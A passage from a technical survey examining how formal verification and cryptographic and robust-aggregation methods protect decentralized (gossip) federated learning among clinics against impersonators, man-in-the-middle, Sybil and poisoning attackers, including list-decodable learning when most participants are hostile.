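The φ1 result still holds in a limited form despite these objections. In seven small systems, an intruder restricted to the actions in the code has no sure way to keep every score at or below k, even if it sees and remembers everything. The result does not show whether those scores represent good models when one of the participants is lying.

There are good precedents for leaving out so much detail in a first step. Dolev and Yao's description of security protocols also left out nearly everything, including the possibility of breaking the encryption, and still exposed an attack that needed only a change of name. In his thesis, Kurpiewski argues that an analysis doesn't have to certify correctness, since a readable model and a clear formula are valuable in themselves. The valets' code is short enough to check by hand, so a reader can discover that participants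 may skip training or that the impersonator's lies come true. Both would be much harder to spot in a full simulation of gossip learning.

According to the thesis, a model of the card game bridge that leaves out how tricks are resolved could undermine the analysis of the players' reasoning, while too much detail made models of more than ten drones unmanageably large. Kurpiewski also warns that it is "deceptively easy" to write a formula that looks right but doesn't express what its author meant. He advises looking for a mistake in the model or the formula when a result is surprising.

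Separating claimed quality from true quality looks feasible in a small system. A second score with three possible values multiplies the number of states by at most three for each agent. The impersonator system with three agents would grow from 79,806 states to at most 2.2 million, well below the 6.5 million that STV built and checked for one formula in under two hours. With five agents, the maximum would be nearly 23 billion states, far more than STV has handled.

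## How does the result depend on the network, the merging rule and the attacker?

Suppose Ash, Birch and Elm form a ring, and malicious software has taken over Elm's machine. Ash and Birch are honest, and each has a model with a score of 2. A model is good if its score is above 1. The impersonator at Elm sends Ash a model with a score of 0. Ash merges it with its own model and sends the result to Birch, which merges that result with its own model in the same way.

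| Merging rule | Ash | Birch | Good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | Birch's only |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | None |

When the merging rule is the maximum, the attack has no effect and every honest clinic keeps a good model. With the average, at least one honest clinic has a good model, but not all do. With the minimum, no clinic has one.

Under averaging, the damage halves with each step away from the attacker. A third honest clinic would end with 1.75 and a fourth with 1.875. If Ash and Birch train properly before every exchange, Ash returns to 2 each time but the next 0 pulls it back to 1, so the impersonator can deny Ash a good model indefinitely. Birch never drops below 1.5. If they stop training, a second exchange leaves them with 0.5 and 1, and neither model is good.

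The result also depends on rounding. The scores in the 2023 study are whole numbers, so if Birch averages 2 and 1, it has to round 1.5 up or down. If it rounds down, nobody has a good model after the first exchange. Under the minimum rule, the order of messages also affects the result. If Ash sends its model to Birch before the 0 arrives, Birch still has a 2 at the end of the first exchange and loses it only in the second.

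Kurpiewski and colleagues' text gives the maximum as the merging rule, but a comment in their code gives the average, so either of the first two rows could describe their protocol. Averaging would help explain why STV found φ2 true, meaning the intruder can always keep someone's score at or below k. If k is 1, an impersonator that always sends 0 keeps the next clinic in the ring at or below that score after every exchange. But averaging can't explain the result for the smallest impersonator system, because with only one honest participant the two formulas should agree under any merging rule.

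### An attacker with a fixed strategy

Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, returned to the impersonator with a different program. They translated the valets' code by hand for UPPAAL, a model checker that can test whether a property holds on every run but can't search for an attacker's strategy. They therefore chose the strategy themselves and made the impersonator always share a model of the lowest quality. Then they checked this formula, in which A means "on every run":

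φcompr = AG(some honest participant i is not waiting, or has qᵢ < 2)

The formula φcompr is false only if some run reaches a moment when every honest participant has finished its exchanges and has a score of 2. It is slightly weaker than Jamroga and Kim's reading, that at least one participant is compromised on every run, because a clinic that is still training also satisfies it.

A "true" result would show that one simple strategy always keeps at least one honest participant from finishing with the top score, whereas a "false" result would show only that this strategy can fail.

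Jamroga and Kim don't state which result they got for the valets. They give only the number of states and the running times. For their other example, a postal election, they report that the formula held in every case.

The answer depends on the merging rule and can be worked out by hand. With the maximum, the impersonator's zeros don't lower any clinic's score. All the honest clinics can train properly in two rounds, reach a score of 2 and wait, so φcompr is false. With the average or the minimum, the clinic after the impersonator ends every exchange with a score of at most 1 and can't start waiting until the exchange is over, so φcompr is true. Jamroga and Kim don't say which rule their translation used.

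The running times show how much easier the new question is. UPPAAL checked four honest participants and an impersonator in 123 seconds on a laptop processor. STV, which was computing what the intruder could force, had taken about seven hours on a large server for each formula about a system of five agents.

### Removing variables

Jamroga and Kim mainly wanted to shrink the graph of states by deleting variables from the description. If the description no longer records how much data Ash has gathered, states that differed only in that record become a single state. Wherever the original used the record, the reduced version allows every outcome the record could have led to, so Ash's training may now end well or badly whatever Ash did earlier.

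The reduced version contains every run of the original, plus some that the original doesn't allow, so a property that holds on every run of the reduced version also holds on every run of the original. Jamroga and Kim (2022) proved the method correct when they introduced it. A failure in the reduced version doesn't prove that the original fails, because it may occur only on one of the extra runs. The tool can also build a version that contains only some of the original's runs, and any failure in that version is also a failure in the original.

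The user has to choose which variables to delete, and a bad choice makes the check inconclusive. For the valets, Jamroga and Kim deleted everything about an honest participant except its score. With five agents, this cut the number of states from about 21 million to 150,000. UPPAAL could then check seven agents, which took more than 11 minutes, but it ran out of memory with eight.

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and Penczek, 2025) extended the method to systems in which the length of a delay matters. The published models of the valets have no clock, so they represent a man in the middle that holds a model for a second the same way as one that holds it for a week.

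### Twenty-seven variants

In *Scalable Verification of Social Explainable AI by Variable Abstraction*, Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski (2024) combined three merging rules (maximum, average and minimum) with three networks and three attack settings (no attacker, a man in the middle and an impersonator) to make 27 variants of the protocol. The attackers have much the same powers as in 2023.

The first network is the ring, where odd-numbered participants now send first. The second is a tree, in which models travel only downwards. With five clinics, Ash sends to Birch and Cedar, and Birch sends to Dale and Elm. The third is the reversed cascade, in which each clinic receives models from all the clinics before it and then sends its own to all the clinics after it, so Ash, the first, only sends and Elm, the last, only receives.

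The network determines how far an attack spreads in one exchange. Suppose an impersonator takes Ash's place and sends only zeros, the other four clinics start with a score of 2, and they merge by averaging. Working through the messages by hand gives these scores:

| Network | Birch | Cedar | Dale | Elm | Scores above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tree | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
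| Reversed cascade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(For the cascade, the table assumes that each clinic's messages arrive in alphabetical order. In any other order, the scores are still at most 1.)

The harm an impersonator can do depends on its position as well as the shape of the network. In the tree or the cascade, an impersonator in Elm's place harms nobody because it has nobody to send to. In a ring, an impersonator always has a clinic to send to, whichever position it takes. The tree and the cascade can also keep a good model from spreading, even with the maximum rule and no attacker. If Elm has the only good model, no other clinic receives it, whereas in a ring it would eventually reach all five.

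Jamroga and colleagues checked three formulas about every run, ϕ1 to ϕ3, which are different from the φ1 and φ2 of 2023. They did not examine which participants an attack harms.

### Why average quality never had to rise

The first of the three formulas is meant to show that the system never gets stuck in a state where no participant can do anything. As printed, it begins with "false implies", which makes it true of any system. Yet Jamroga and colleagues report that it failed in a few cases, so they must have checked a different formula, probably one with "true" in place of "false".

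The second formula, ϕ2, requires the average score to rise above 0 at some point on every run. It failed in all 27 variants, including the nine with no attacker. Jamroga and colleagues don't describe the counterexample that UPPAAL found, but their protocol allows an obvious one. As in 2023, participants can all skip training. Every score then stays at 0, since the maximum, average and minimum of two zeros are all 0.

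The failure comes from the protocol, not from how UPPAAL checks it. By default, UPPAAL includes runs that stop partway, which would make almost any guarantee about the future fail. Jamroga and colleagues changed their models to exclude such runs before checking.

The failures of ϕ2 therefore give a designer no information about attacks. With a man in the middle, they follow from the failures without an attacker, because the man in the middle may choose to intercept nothing. Every run that is possible without it is still possible when it is present, so if a guarantee about all runs fails in an honest network, it also fails in one with a man in the middle.

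### What flawless learning guarantees

The third formula sets aside the participants that don't learn. Let L mean that every honest participant's latest training was successful, and let q̄ be the average of the honest participants' scores. The formula is:

ϕ3 = AG(L → AF(L → q̄ > 0))

The property requires that, whenever all honest participants have trained successfully, every continuation of the run reaches a point where either someone's latest training was unsuccessful or the average score is above 0. Only runs in which everyone keeps training successfully can violate it. It is close to the property that every run with proper learning reaches a good model, which the 2023 study did not report checking.

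ϕ3 held in all the systems checked with more than one agent, for every network, merging rule and attack setting. The report of the exceptions contains a slip. Jamroga and colleagues write that ϕ1 and ϕ2 failed only in some systems with one agent, but in the next paragraph they say that ϕ2 failed in every case. They evidently mean ϕ1 and ϕ3. On that reading, ϕ3 failed only when there was one agent and the attacker was an impersonator. A likely reason is that the impersonator had replaced the only participant, leaving no honest scores to average.

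The success is less impressive than it looks, because ϕ3 requires much less than a good model after each exchange. The success covers an impersonator that sends zeros to clinics that keep the minimum, a combination that left nobody with a good model in the opening example.

The threshold in ϕ3 is low. Scores in the 2023 code can't fall below 0. If that is also true here, an exact average above 0 means only that at least one score is above 0. For example, four clinics with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.25 and pass. So although ϕ3 uses an average over all honest participants, it gives only an existential guarantee, with k = 0.

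The promise can also be met by scores that last only until the next exchange. Suppose Ash and Birch start at 0, use the minimum rule and are in a ring with the impersonator. Both train properly and reach 1, so the average is 1 and the promise is met. Then the impersonator's 0 arrives, and after the exchange both clinics are back at 0. Jamroga and colleagues exclude runs in which participants wait forever, so Ash and Birch must train again. They reach 1, which meets the promise a second time, and drop back to 0 in the next exchange. ϕ3 is true on this run even though no honest clinic has a score above 0 after any exchange.

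The same reasoning works for every merging rule, which explains why the rule made no difference to the result. In the 2023 code, the step that records a successful training also raises the participant's score, unless the score is already 2. If the 2024 models do the same, then the last participant's score is at least 1 when it successfully completes its training. The other scores can't be negative, so the average is above 0 whatever the attacker has sent to anyone else. This argument holds for any number of participants.

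A formula that could tell the merging rules apart would have to look at the scores after each exchange. For a universal guarantee, it could be:

AG((L ∧ shared) → (q₁ > k ∧ … ∧ qₙ > k))

The scores are those of the honest participants, and "shared" is true only immediately after an exchange. Replacing each ∧ between the scores with ∨ would give the existential version. With k = 1, the opening example violates the universal version under averaging and both versions under the minimum. Under the maximum, it satisfies both. But a clinic that has trained well only once has a score of 1, so the formula would also have to apply only after everyone had trained often enough.

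### How large a network the check can cover

Removing variables roughly doubled the number of participants that UPPAAL could handle. The figures below are for ϕ3 in a ring without an attacker, where participants average their scores. The first reduction deletes each participant's record of how complete its data are and whether its training succeeded. The second also deletes the amount of data and the training counter.

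| Participants | States, full version | States, first reduction | States, second reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,832 | 81 | 53 |
| 3 | 363,013 | 625 | 327 |
| 4 | 25,216,704 | 4,851 | 1,995 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 37,790 | 12,014 |
| 8 | Out of memory | 19,059,651 | 2,724,787 |
| 9 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 16,672,836 |

Checking four participants took 213 seconds in the full version and almost no time in either reduced version. Checking nine took about five and a half minutes, and checking ten needed more than the machine's 16 GB of memory. The second reduction was too coarse to give an answer for ϕ1.

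Both reductions delete the record of whether training succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the printed formula because L depends on that record. The tool lets a user limit a deletion to certain stages of the protocol, which might explain how L could still be evaluated in the reduced versions, but Jamroga and colleagues don't mention doing this.

Nine participants is still a small network, and checking it doesn't establish what happens in a larger one. Jamroga and colleagues cite a common conjecture that a protocol that can fail will often do so in a fairly small system. They accept that finding no failure in small systems only strengthens confidence. A mathematical proof can avoid this size limit. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026) proves that the part of a gossip-learning design that participants use to reach agreement is safe and, under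 certain conditions, makes progress. Its experiments use networks of up to 100 participants.

### Choosing whom to trust

Participants in the 27 variants merge every model they receive. In the 2023 description they could reject a model because of its quality, but an impersonator can lie about its quality. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and colleagues propose in *Trust topologies in verification of social explainable AI* that the decision depend on the sender instead. A trust topology maps who trusts whom, with an arrow from Ash to Birch if Ash is willing to accept models from Birch. It is separate from the network, which determines who can send to whom.

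In the opening example, suppose Ash trusts Birch but not Elm. Ash rejects the impersonator's 0, and both honest clinics keep their 2 even under the minimum rule. But each clinic in a ring receives models from only one other clinic, so Ash stops learning from the others when it rejects Elm. If Elm were honest, Ash would lose any good model that reached it through Elm.

A map drawn up in advance also offers little protection when malicious software takes over a machine that others already trust. The proposal doesn't explain how participants would form or revise their trust. The map helps against a man in the middle only if Ash can tell who really sent a model.

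Jamroga and colleagues call trust topologies "central to mitigating these threats", but they describe the idea as work in progress and report no checks of it. Kurpiewski's slides for a November 2023 talk, *Trust Topologies in Verification of Social Explainable AI*, give an example with three agents and list verification among the goals. His publication list on dblp, last updated in May 2024, contains no later paper devoted to trust topologies.

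## How much do authentication and encryption solve?

A list of trusted senders helps Ash only if Ash can tell who sent each model, and digital signatures make that possible. Each clinic creates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key secret and gives the verification key to the other clinics. Birch signs every model it sends, and anyone with its verification key can check that the holder of its signing key signed exactly that model. If an attacker on the link changes a parameter from 0.50 to 9.80, or sends its own model under Birch's name, the check fails and the receiver discards the model.

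Signing only the model allows two attacks. An attacker could record a model that Birch signed in round 3 and deliver it again in round 40, and the signature would still be valid. The attacker could also give Dale a model that Birch meant for Cedar. Both attacks fail if Birch signs the round number and the recipient's name along with the model. Encryption stops the attacker from reading the models and picking out the worst ones for Elm, but the attacker can still see who is sending to whom.

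Authentication and encryption depend on having the right keys. In a large network, participants usually look them up in a directory, and whoever controls the directory can hand out false ones. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) describes this attack on messaging apps. When Alice contacts Bob, the attacker suppresses Bob's real key and supplies a false one linked to social media profiles that the attacker controls. If Alice mistakes the profiles for Bob's, the app confirms the match. Key transparency greatly reduces this risk by letting users' own apps verify the keys they get from the directory.

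Even when participants have the right keys, an attacker can still drop or delay messages, take over a clinic's machine or, where anyone may join, create fake participants.

### The two attackers of the 2023 study

If each signature covers the recipient's name and the round number, the man in the middle that Kurpiewski and colleagues describe can only delay or drop models.

An attacker who drops messages can still stop the ring. Suppose the attacker drops every model from Dale to Elm. Elm receives before it sends, so it never sends to Ash, Ash never sends to Birch, and all three wait. Cedar and Dale finish the first round, but in the second Cedar waits for Birch and Dale waits for Cedar. If the clinics instead carry on after a time limit, Elm loses only what it would have learned from the others. But it has just 200 X-rays of its own, so without the others its model may stay below the quality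 threshold. A universal guarantee is therefore still impossible, although the attacker can no longer choose which models a clinic merges.

Signatures don't stop the impersonator, because malicious code on Birch's machine can sign a worthless model with Birch's key.

Signatures do leave evidence, however. If Elm sends 9.80 to Dale and 0.80 to Ash in a round where it should send everyone the same value, Dale and Ash can compare the two signed messages and prove that Elm cheated. Such evidence helps honest participants agree on what someone sent. With signatures and reliable delivery, they can agree no matter how many of the others are faulty, as *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) recounts. Without signatures, n participants can withstand f faulty ones only if n > 3f. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the value is a good one, and Dale and Ash may still agree on 9.80.

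### Starting without any keys

Encryption cannot replace authentication. If Ash sets up an encrypted link with a stranger who claims to be Birch, and the stranger sets up another with the real Birch, the stranger can read everything sent over both links.

*Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) works out what security is possible when the attacker controls every link and nobody has any keys in advance. It studies secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a function, such as an average, of their private inputs without learning more about one another's inputs than the output reveals. Earlier protocols all assumed authenticated links.

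Without authenticated links, an attacker can always split the honest parties into disjoint groups and run the protocol separately with each group, playing the part of everyone outside it. No protocol can prevent this, because the members of a group can't tell the attacker from the parties it is playing. Barak and colleagues proved that a protocol can prevent essentially everything else. The groups never overlap, and the attacker can't change a group once it has chosen it. Within each group, the computation is as secure as it would be over authenticated links. The groups are connected only in that the attacker can finish with one and use the output to choose its inputs for the next.

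Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the theorem covers any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently and any number of corrupt parties, if the attacker chooses them in advance. It doesn't guarantee that anyone gets an output, because the attacker can stop a run. An honest majority wouldn't change that, since the attacker can make every group so small that the attacker itself impersonates most of the parties.

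In the first of the construction's two stages, each party creates a pair of keys and sends its verification key to all the others. The attacker can replace any of these keys in transit. Each party then signs the list of all the keys it now holds and sends out the signature. It stops if any signature it receives is invalid or refers to a different list.

If Ash and Birch have each other's real keys, the attacker can't forge Birch's signature, so Ash continues only if Birch has signed the same list. Groups can't overlap, because if Birch and Cedar also have each other's real keys, Cedar's list must match Birch's and therefore Ash's, which puts all three in one group.

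In the second stage, each group runs an ordinary secure protocol over the links that its keys protect. The list of keys is the session's name, so groups with different lists are in different sessions, and the protocol keeps those sessions independent.

### Six hospitals, split three and three

Suppose six hospitals want to average a parameter of their models. Their values are 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70, so the average should be 0.59. An attacker splits the hospitals into two groups and, in each group, makes up the values of the hospitals that are missing.

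| Group | Hospitals' values | Attacker's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals 1–3 | 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hospitals 4–6 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 | 9.80, 9.80, 9.80 | 5.22 |

Each group computes its average correctly, and every hospital believes that all six took part. But the first group's model reflects only three hospitals' data, and the second group's model is useless, so the universal guarantee has failed. The first group has a usable model only because the attacker chose harmless values for it, so the theorem doesn't provide an existential guarantee either.

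Taking the median wouldn't protect the second group, because the attacker supplied half of its six values. The median, midway between the third and fourth values, is 5.25. Unless the hospitals have some other way to recognise a good model, they can at best produce a list of candidates that includes a good one. The list has to be longer if the attacker makes the groups smaller.

Both groups keep the secrecy that the theorem promises, but the attacker can still work out the total of the other three values from the average, because it knows its own three. If it puts each hospital in a separate group, it learns every hospital's parameter exactly. The definition of security allows this because the attacker learns only what it can compute from the output and its own inputs.

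The attacker can also use what it learns from one group to choose what it enters in the other. If it finishes with hospitals 1–3 first and then enters their average of 0.54 three times in the second group, that group gets 0.59, the correct average for all six. It could also use the first result to design a bad value that looks plausible.

A few authenticated links are enough to prevent the split. Suppose hospital 1 phones hospital 2, hospital 2 phones hospital 3, and so on up to hospital 6, and in each call both hospitals read out their verification keys. By the same reasoning as for Ash, Birch and Cedar, all six must then have the same list or stop. This takes five calls, whereas checking every pair would take fifteen. But if the attacker has taken over hospital 3, that hospital can give its two neighbours different lists, and hospitals 1 and 2 can end up in a different group from 4, 5 and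 6. In a longer 2007 version of their paper, Barak and colleagues apply their results to networks where only some links are authenticated, which they say is true of most networks.

Vaya (2010), in *(Unconditional) Secure Multiparty Computation with Man-in-the-middle Attacks*, considers an attacker that controls only some of the links but has unlimited computing power, so signatures are useless against it. Some links are fully secure. The attacker can read but not alter others, and can tamper partly or fully with the rest. Vaya's definition of security does not fully protect some honest parties, which Vaya calls "sacrificed". If the attacker fully controls most of Elm's links, Elm may be unable to enter its real model or receive the right result. If the attacker can only read those links, Elm may lose its privacy but still get the right result. This guarantee lies between the existential and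 the universal, because it covers every honest party with enough good links, but the attacker's choice of links determines which parties those are.

### One machine with many names, and one name with many machines

Without a central authority, the Sybil attacks that Douceur described are possible even in a network where every message reaches everyone within a limited time and no attacker can block it.

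Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop attackers from joining under many false names. If a network admits anyone whom five members vouch for, five attackers already inside can vouch for any number of invented participants. Even a single weak machine with no accomplices can join under many names if the members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members, it can take the test from five of them under one name, from the next five under another, and so on, until it has 20 names that five honest members each have vouched for.

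False identities reduce the number of hostile machines a learning protocol can withstand. If a merging rule tolerates 20% hostile updates and each hostile machine can pass as four participants, the rule tolerates only 5% hostile machines.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended trusted certification or offered no solution. It calls certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but an authority must then ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity. Five clinics could rely on a medical register for this. An app that anyone can install would need some other authority. Douceur points out that systems often depend on one implicitly. For example, a storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses.

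The opposite problem arises when a thief copies Ash's signing key while the real Ash stays in the network, so that two machines share one name. *Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2013) gives this as one reason to study when honest machines can agree on a value even though some machines share names. Let n be the number of machines, ℓ the number of names and t the maximum number of Byzantine machines, with n > 3t. If every message arrives on time, agreement is possible exactly when ℓ > 3t. If the network may lose a finite number of messages, the condition is ℓ > (n + 3t)/2.

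With Ash's key stolen, there are six machines, five names and one Byzantine machine. Five names exceed both thresholds, 3 and 4.5, so the clinics can still agree in either kind of network. A second thief with another clinic's key would raise t to 2, and five names would then be too few even if every message arrived on time.

Adding honest machines can also make agreement impossible. With four names and one Byzantine machine in a network that may lose messages, four machines can agree but five can't. These limits exist because a Byzantine machine can send several messages to the same recipient in one round, as if they came from several machines with the same name. If it can send each recipient only one message per round, and honest machines can count identical messages, t + 1 names are enough.

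*Homonyms with forgeable identifiers* covers attackers that can use other names as well as their own. If t machines are Byzantine, attackers can forge k of the ℓ names, where k is at least t, and every message arrives on time, agreement requires ℓ > 2t + k. If the machines use signatures and attackers can forge at most k of them, agreement requires only ℓ > t + k. Five clinics with different names and one Byzantine machine among them could therefore tolerate two forgeable names without signatures and three with them.

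However, agreement doesn't guarantee a good model. It requires all honest machines to decide on the same value, and if they all propose the same value, they must choose it. If their proposals differ, as they almost always will when clinics train on different X-rays, the machines can settle on a bad value and still satisfy the definition.

### Computing a robust rule without a server

The clinics therefore need a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of bad updates, and a trustworthy way to compute it. A central server could leave out updates, change the result or reconstruct patients' data. Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, built a compiler that turns a rule designed for a trusted server into a protocol in which participants do the server's work together. The researchers assume that links between participants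 are authenticated and secure, and that the proportion of hostile participants is limited.

At the start of a round, the participants choose a committee at random. Each participant first commits to some random bits, which it can't change later. Then everyone reveals their bits, and the combined bits determine the committee. The choice is random as long as at least one participant is honest.

The committee must be large enough that it almost never has a hostile majority. Franzese and colleagues allow a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If a tenth of participants are hostile, 46 members are enough. The number rises to 60 if the protocol must also tolerate 10% of the honest members dropping out.

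Next, each participant trains its model and puts the update into the form the rule requires. It splits the update into secret shares and sends one to each committee member. Suppose Ash's value is 5, Birch's is 3 and the committee has three members. Ash picks a random line that starts at 5, say 5 + 2x, and sends the members its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Birch picks 3 + 4x and sends 7, 11 and 15. Each member adds its two shares, which gives 14, 20 and 26. These totals lie on the line 8 + 6x, so any two members can work out from their totals that the sum is 8 without learning the 5 or the 3.

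(Real protocols do this arithmetic with remainders, so a single share reveals nothing, and use curves instead of lines when the committee is larger.) Two dishonest members could combine their shares of Ash's value to recover the 5, which is one reason the committee needs an honest majority.

Each participant must also prove to the committee that its hidden update has the right form. In robust stochastic aggregation, or RSA (unrelated to the encryption method of that name), an update has one bit per parameter, showing whether the participant's value is above or below the shared one. A value of 9.80 therefore has no more influence than one just above the shared value. To check that a hidden entry x is 0 or 1, the committee computes x(1 − x) from the shares and confirms that the result is 0.

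The committee doesn't check that the bits come from honest training. A hostile participant could produce any string by starting from a bad enough model, and the rule has to withstand that anyway. Checking only the form of the bits saves a great deal of computation. Finally, the committee applies the rule to the shares, and each member sends the result to every participant. Participants accept the result that most members sent.

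With 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, a round under the RSA aggregation rule took one committee member about 46 seconds of processor time, not counting the time messages spend on the network. Training typically takes at least 1,000 rounds, or nearly 13 hours of processor time, and the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Franzese and colleagues also compiled two other rules, FLTrust, which took about six times as long per round, and centred clipping, which took about thirty times as long. But both needed so many fewer rounds that they reached a good model sooner than RSA in tests on handwritten letters.

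### Only as good as the rule

Franzese and colleagues prove that the committee computes the chosen rule correctly from the updates that participants submit. The quality of the resulting model depends on the rule. All honest participants receive the same model, as they do with an honest server, so a failure of the rule affects all of them.

Franzese and colleagues tested centred clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model, with 50 participants, ten of them hostile. On handwritten letters, spread evenly among the participants, accuracy was 91.7% without an attack and never fell below 90.8% under four attacks. On CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 32.8% under an attack called "A Little Is Enough", in which hostile participants keep their changes small enough to pass for normal variation. They ran these tests without the cryptography,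 but a perfectly secure committee would have sent the same damaged model to all 40 honest participants. The attackers made up 20% of the participants, more than the 15% maximum allowed by the theory behind centred clipping.

Compiling a rule can even leave it without a proof of robustness. To make updates easier to check, Franzese and colleagues changed centred clipping so that it limits each parameter separately instead of the overall size of the update. The original proof doesn't cover this version, so they rely on experiments, in which the two versions performed similarly.

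### Newer designs

Other designs also combine robustness with privacy. *Giskard* (2026) is meant for large decentralized networks, and *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) covers networks where messages may arrive arbitrarily late.

*Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does not use a committee. Each participant starts by publishing a commitment W = gʷhʳ for each parameter, where w is the parameter, r is a random number, and g and h are public. The commitment hides w, and the participant can't later substitute another value without solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. This prevents a hostile participant from using one model when the others compare values and a different one when they add them.

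The participants then compare disguised versions of their values, which reveals the order of the values but not the values themselves. For each parameter, they drop the f largest and f smallest values and average the rest, where f is the maximum number of Byzantine participants. Suppose a sixth, hostile clinic joins the original five and submits 9.80. With f = 1, the clinics drop 9.80 and the lowest value, Dale's 0.40, and average the other four to get 0.62.

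Xu and colleagues prove that all honest participants end each round with identical models if there are more than 3f + 2 participants in total, where f is the number of hostile ones. The proof therefore covers one hostile participant among six clinics, but not among five. They assume that attackers can't read or intercept messages between other participants, so the proof doesn't cover a man in the middle unless something else secures the links.

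A proof also shows that, with at least a certain probability, the final model lies within a bounded distance of the one that training without attackers would have produced. This distance is between the models' parameters, so the bound doesn't by itself guarantee a particular accuracy. In tests on two image datasets, accuracy under three kinds of attack was comparable to accuracy without attacks.

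## Can one good model be guaranteed when most participants are attackers?

Brave's proof covers up to one hostile participant in six, and Franzese and colleagues' committee needs an honest majority. An attacker that can easily invent participants may well exceed both limits. When at least half the participants are attackers, no rule that relies only on what participants send can guarantee a single good model, but such a rule can still guarantee a short list of models that includes a good one.

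### Why a single answer is impossible

Suppose nine clinics each report one parameter, and the right value is 0.60. Three clinics are honest and report 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61. The attacker controls the other six. Three of them report 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, and three report 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21. The server receives three equally tight groups of three values.

The server would receive the same nine numbers if the right value were 0.90, the middle group were the honest one, and the attacker made the other six clinics report the remaining values. Any fixed rule must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and no answer is close to both 0.60 and 0.90. The median, for example, is 0.90, which is wrong in the first case. A rule that picks a group at random is right a third of the time.

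*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes this argument for data that are exactly half honest. The fake half can look just like the real half except for a large shift, so the data don't show which is which.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) shows that the same confusion limits accuracy even when attackers are a minority. If up to f of n participants are hostile, any group of n − f could be the honest one. A deterministic rule can guarantee a model within distance ε of the honest group's best model only if removing another f members from any such group never moves its best model by more than ε. With ten clinics and up to two attackers, any eight clinics and any six of those eight must have best models within ε of each other. When f reaches half of n, the smaller group can be empty. Every model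 fits an empty group equally well, so the condition fails however large ε is.

A server with some data of its own can still produce a single good model when most participants are attackers. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), a small and possibly unrepresentative dataset helps the server filter out malicious updates. Without such data, the server has to keep several candidate models.

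### A short list with one good answer

List-decodable learning takes its name from coding theory, where a decoder that receives a badly damaged message may return a few candidates instead of one. Charikar and colleagues define a problem as (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. The algorithm need not identify which answer that is.

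The list can be short because attackers need many participants to make a false answer plausible. Let γ be the honest share of participants. A server that knows γ can ignore any answer supported by a smaller share than γ. If the remaining answers are so different that no participant supports two of them, their number is at most 1/γ. With 30% honest participants, that means at most three answers. Attackers can also send values close to the honest ones, but these can shift the honest answer only a little.

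Real data are spread out, so groups overlap and the counting is less exact. Suppose honest data follow a bell curve around the right value. A candidate value is plausible only if at least a share γ of the data could form such a curve around it. If the plausible candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each one's curve lies in the region where that curve is the highest. Each region therefore holds at least γ/2 of the data, and the regions don't overlap, so there are at most 2/γ such candidates.

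Charikar and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for many kinds of learning. It gives every data point its own copy of the model's parameters and fits all the copies at once, while keeping them inside a small ellipse. Attackers' points can influence the copies for honest participants' points only by changing the shape of the ellipse. The algorithm treats points that change it a lot as outliers and reduces their weight. It then clusters the fitted copies to produce the list.

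Their theorem applies when each honest point's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is strongly convex. This means that its graph is a bowl that curves upwards at a rate of at least κ everywhere. For any τ up to ½, the algorithm returns a list with

length ≤ 1/((1 − τ)γ), and distance from the best candidate to the true optimum ≤ C·(V/κ)·√(log(2/γ)/(γτ)).

V measures how much the direction in which to adjust the parameters varies among the honest points, and C is an unspecified constant. The designer can choose a larger τ to get a tighter bound on the distance, in exchange for a longer list. With γ = 0.3, setting τ to 0.1 limits the list to three candidates. Setting it to 0.5 allows six and reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.2.

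For estimating an average, the bound is proportional to √(log(2/γ)/γ), where γ is the honest share of the data. The bound roughly doubles when γ falls from 30% to 10%, and at 1% it is about nine times as large as at 30%. If at least 51% of the data are honest, one candidate is enough.

The result for averages also requires at least d/γ data points, where d is the number of parameters. If each participant's model counted as one point, a model with a million parameters and an honest share γ of 30% would need more than three million participants. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a handful of clinics that want to combine their models this way.

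*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) considers a setting closer to collaborative learning, in which each user supplies a batch of data and most batches may be hostile. It describes an earlier algorithm that needs at least roughly 1/γ samples per batch and returns a list whose length is proportional to 1/γ². The algorithm's error shrinks as the batches grow.

### Buying accuracy with a longer list

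For bell-curve data, theorists already knew that no list of about 1/γ candidates, or of any fixed power of 1/γ, can avoid an error that grows as γ shrinks. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could do better. They proved that one candidate can be within any chosen distance ε of the true average if the list has

exp(O(log²(1/γ)/ε²))

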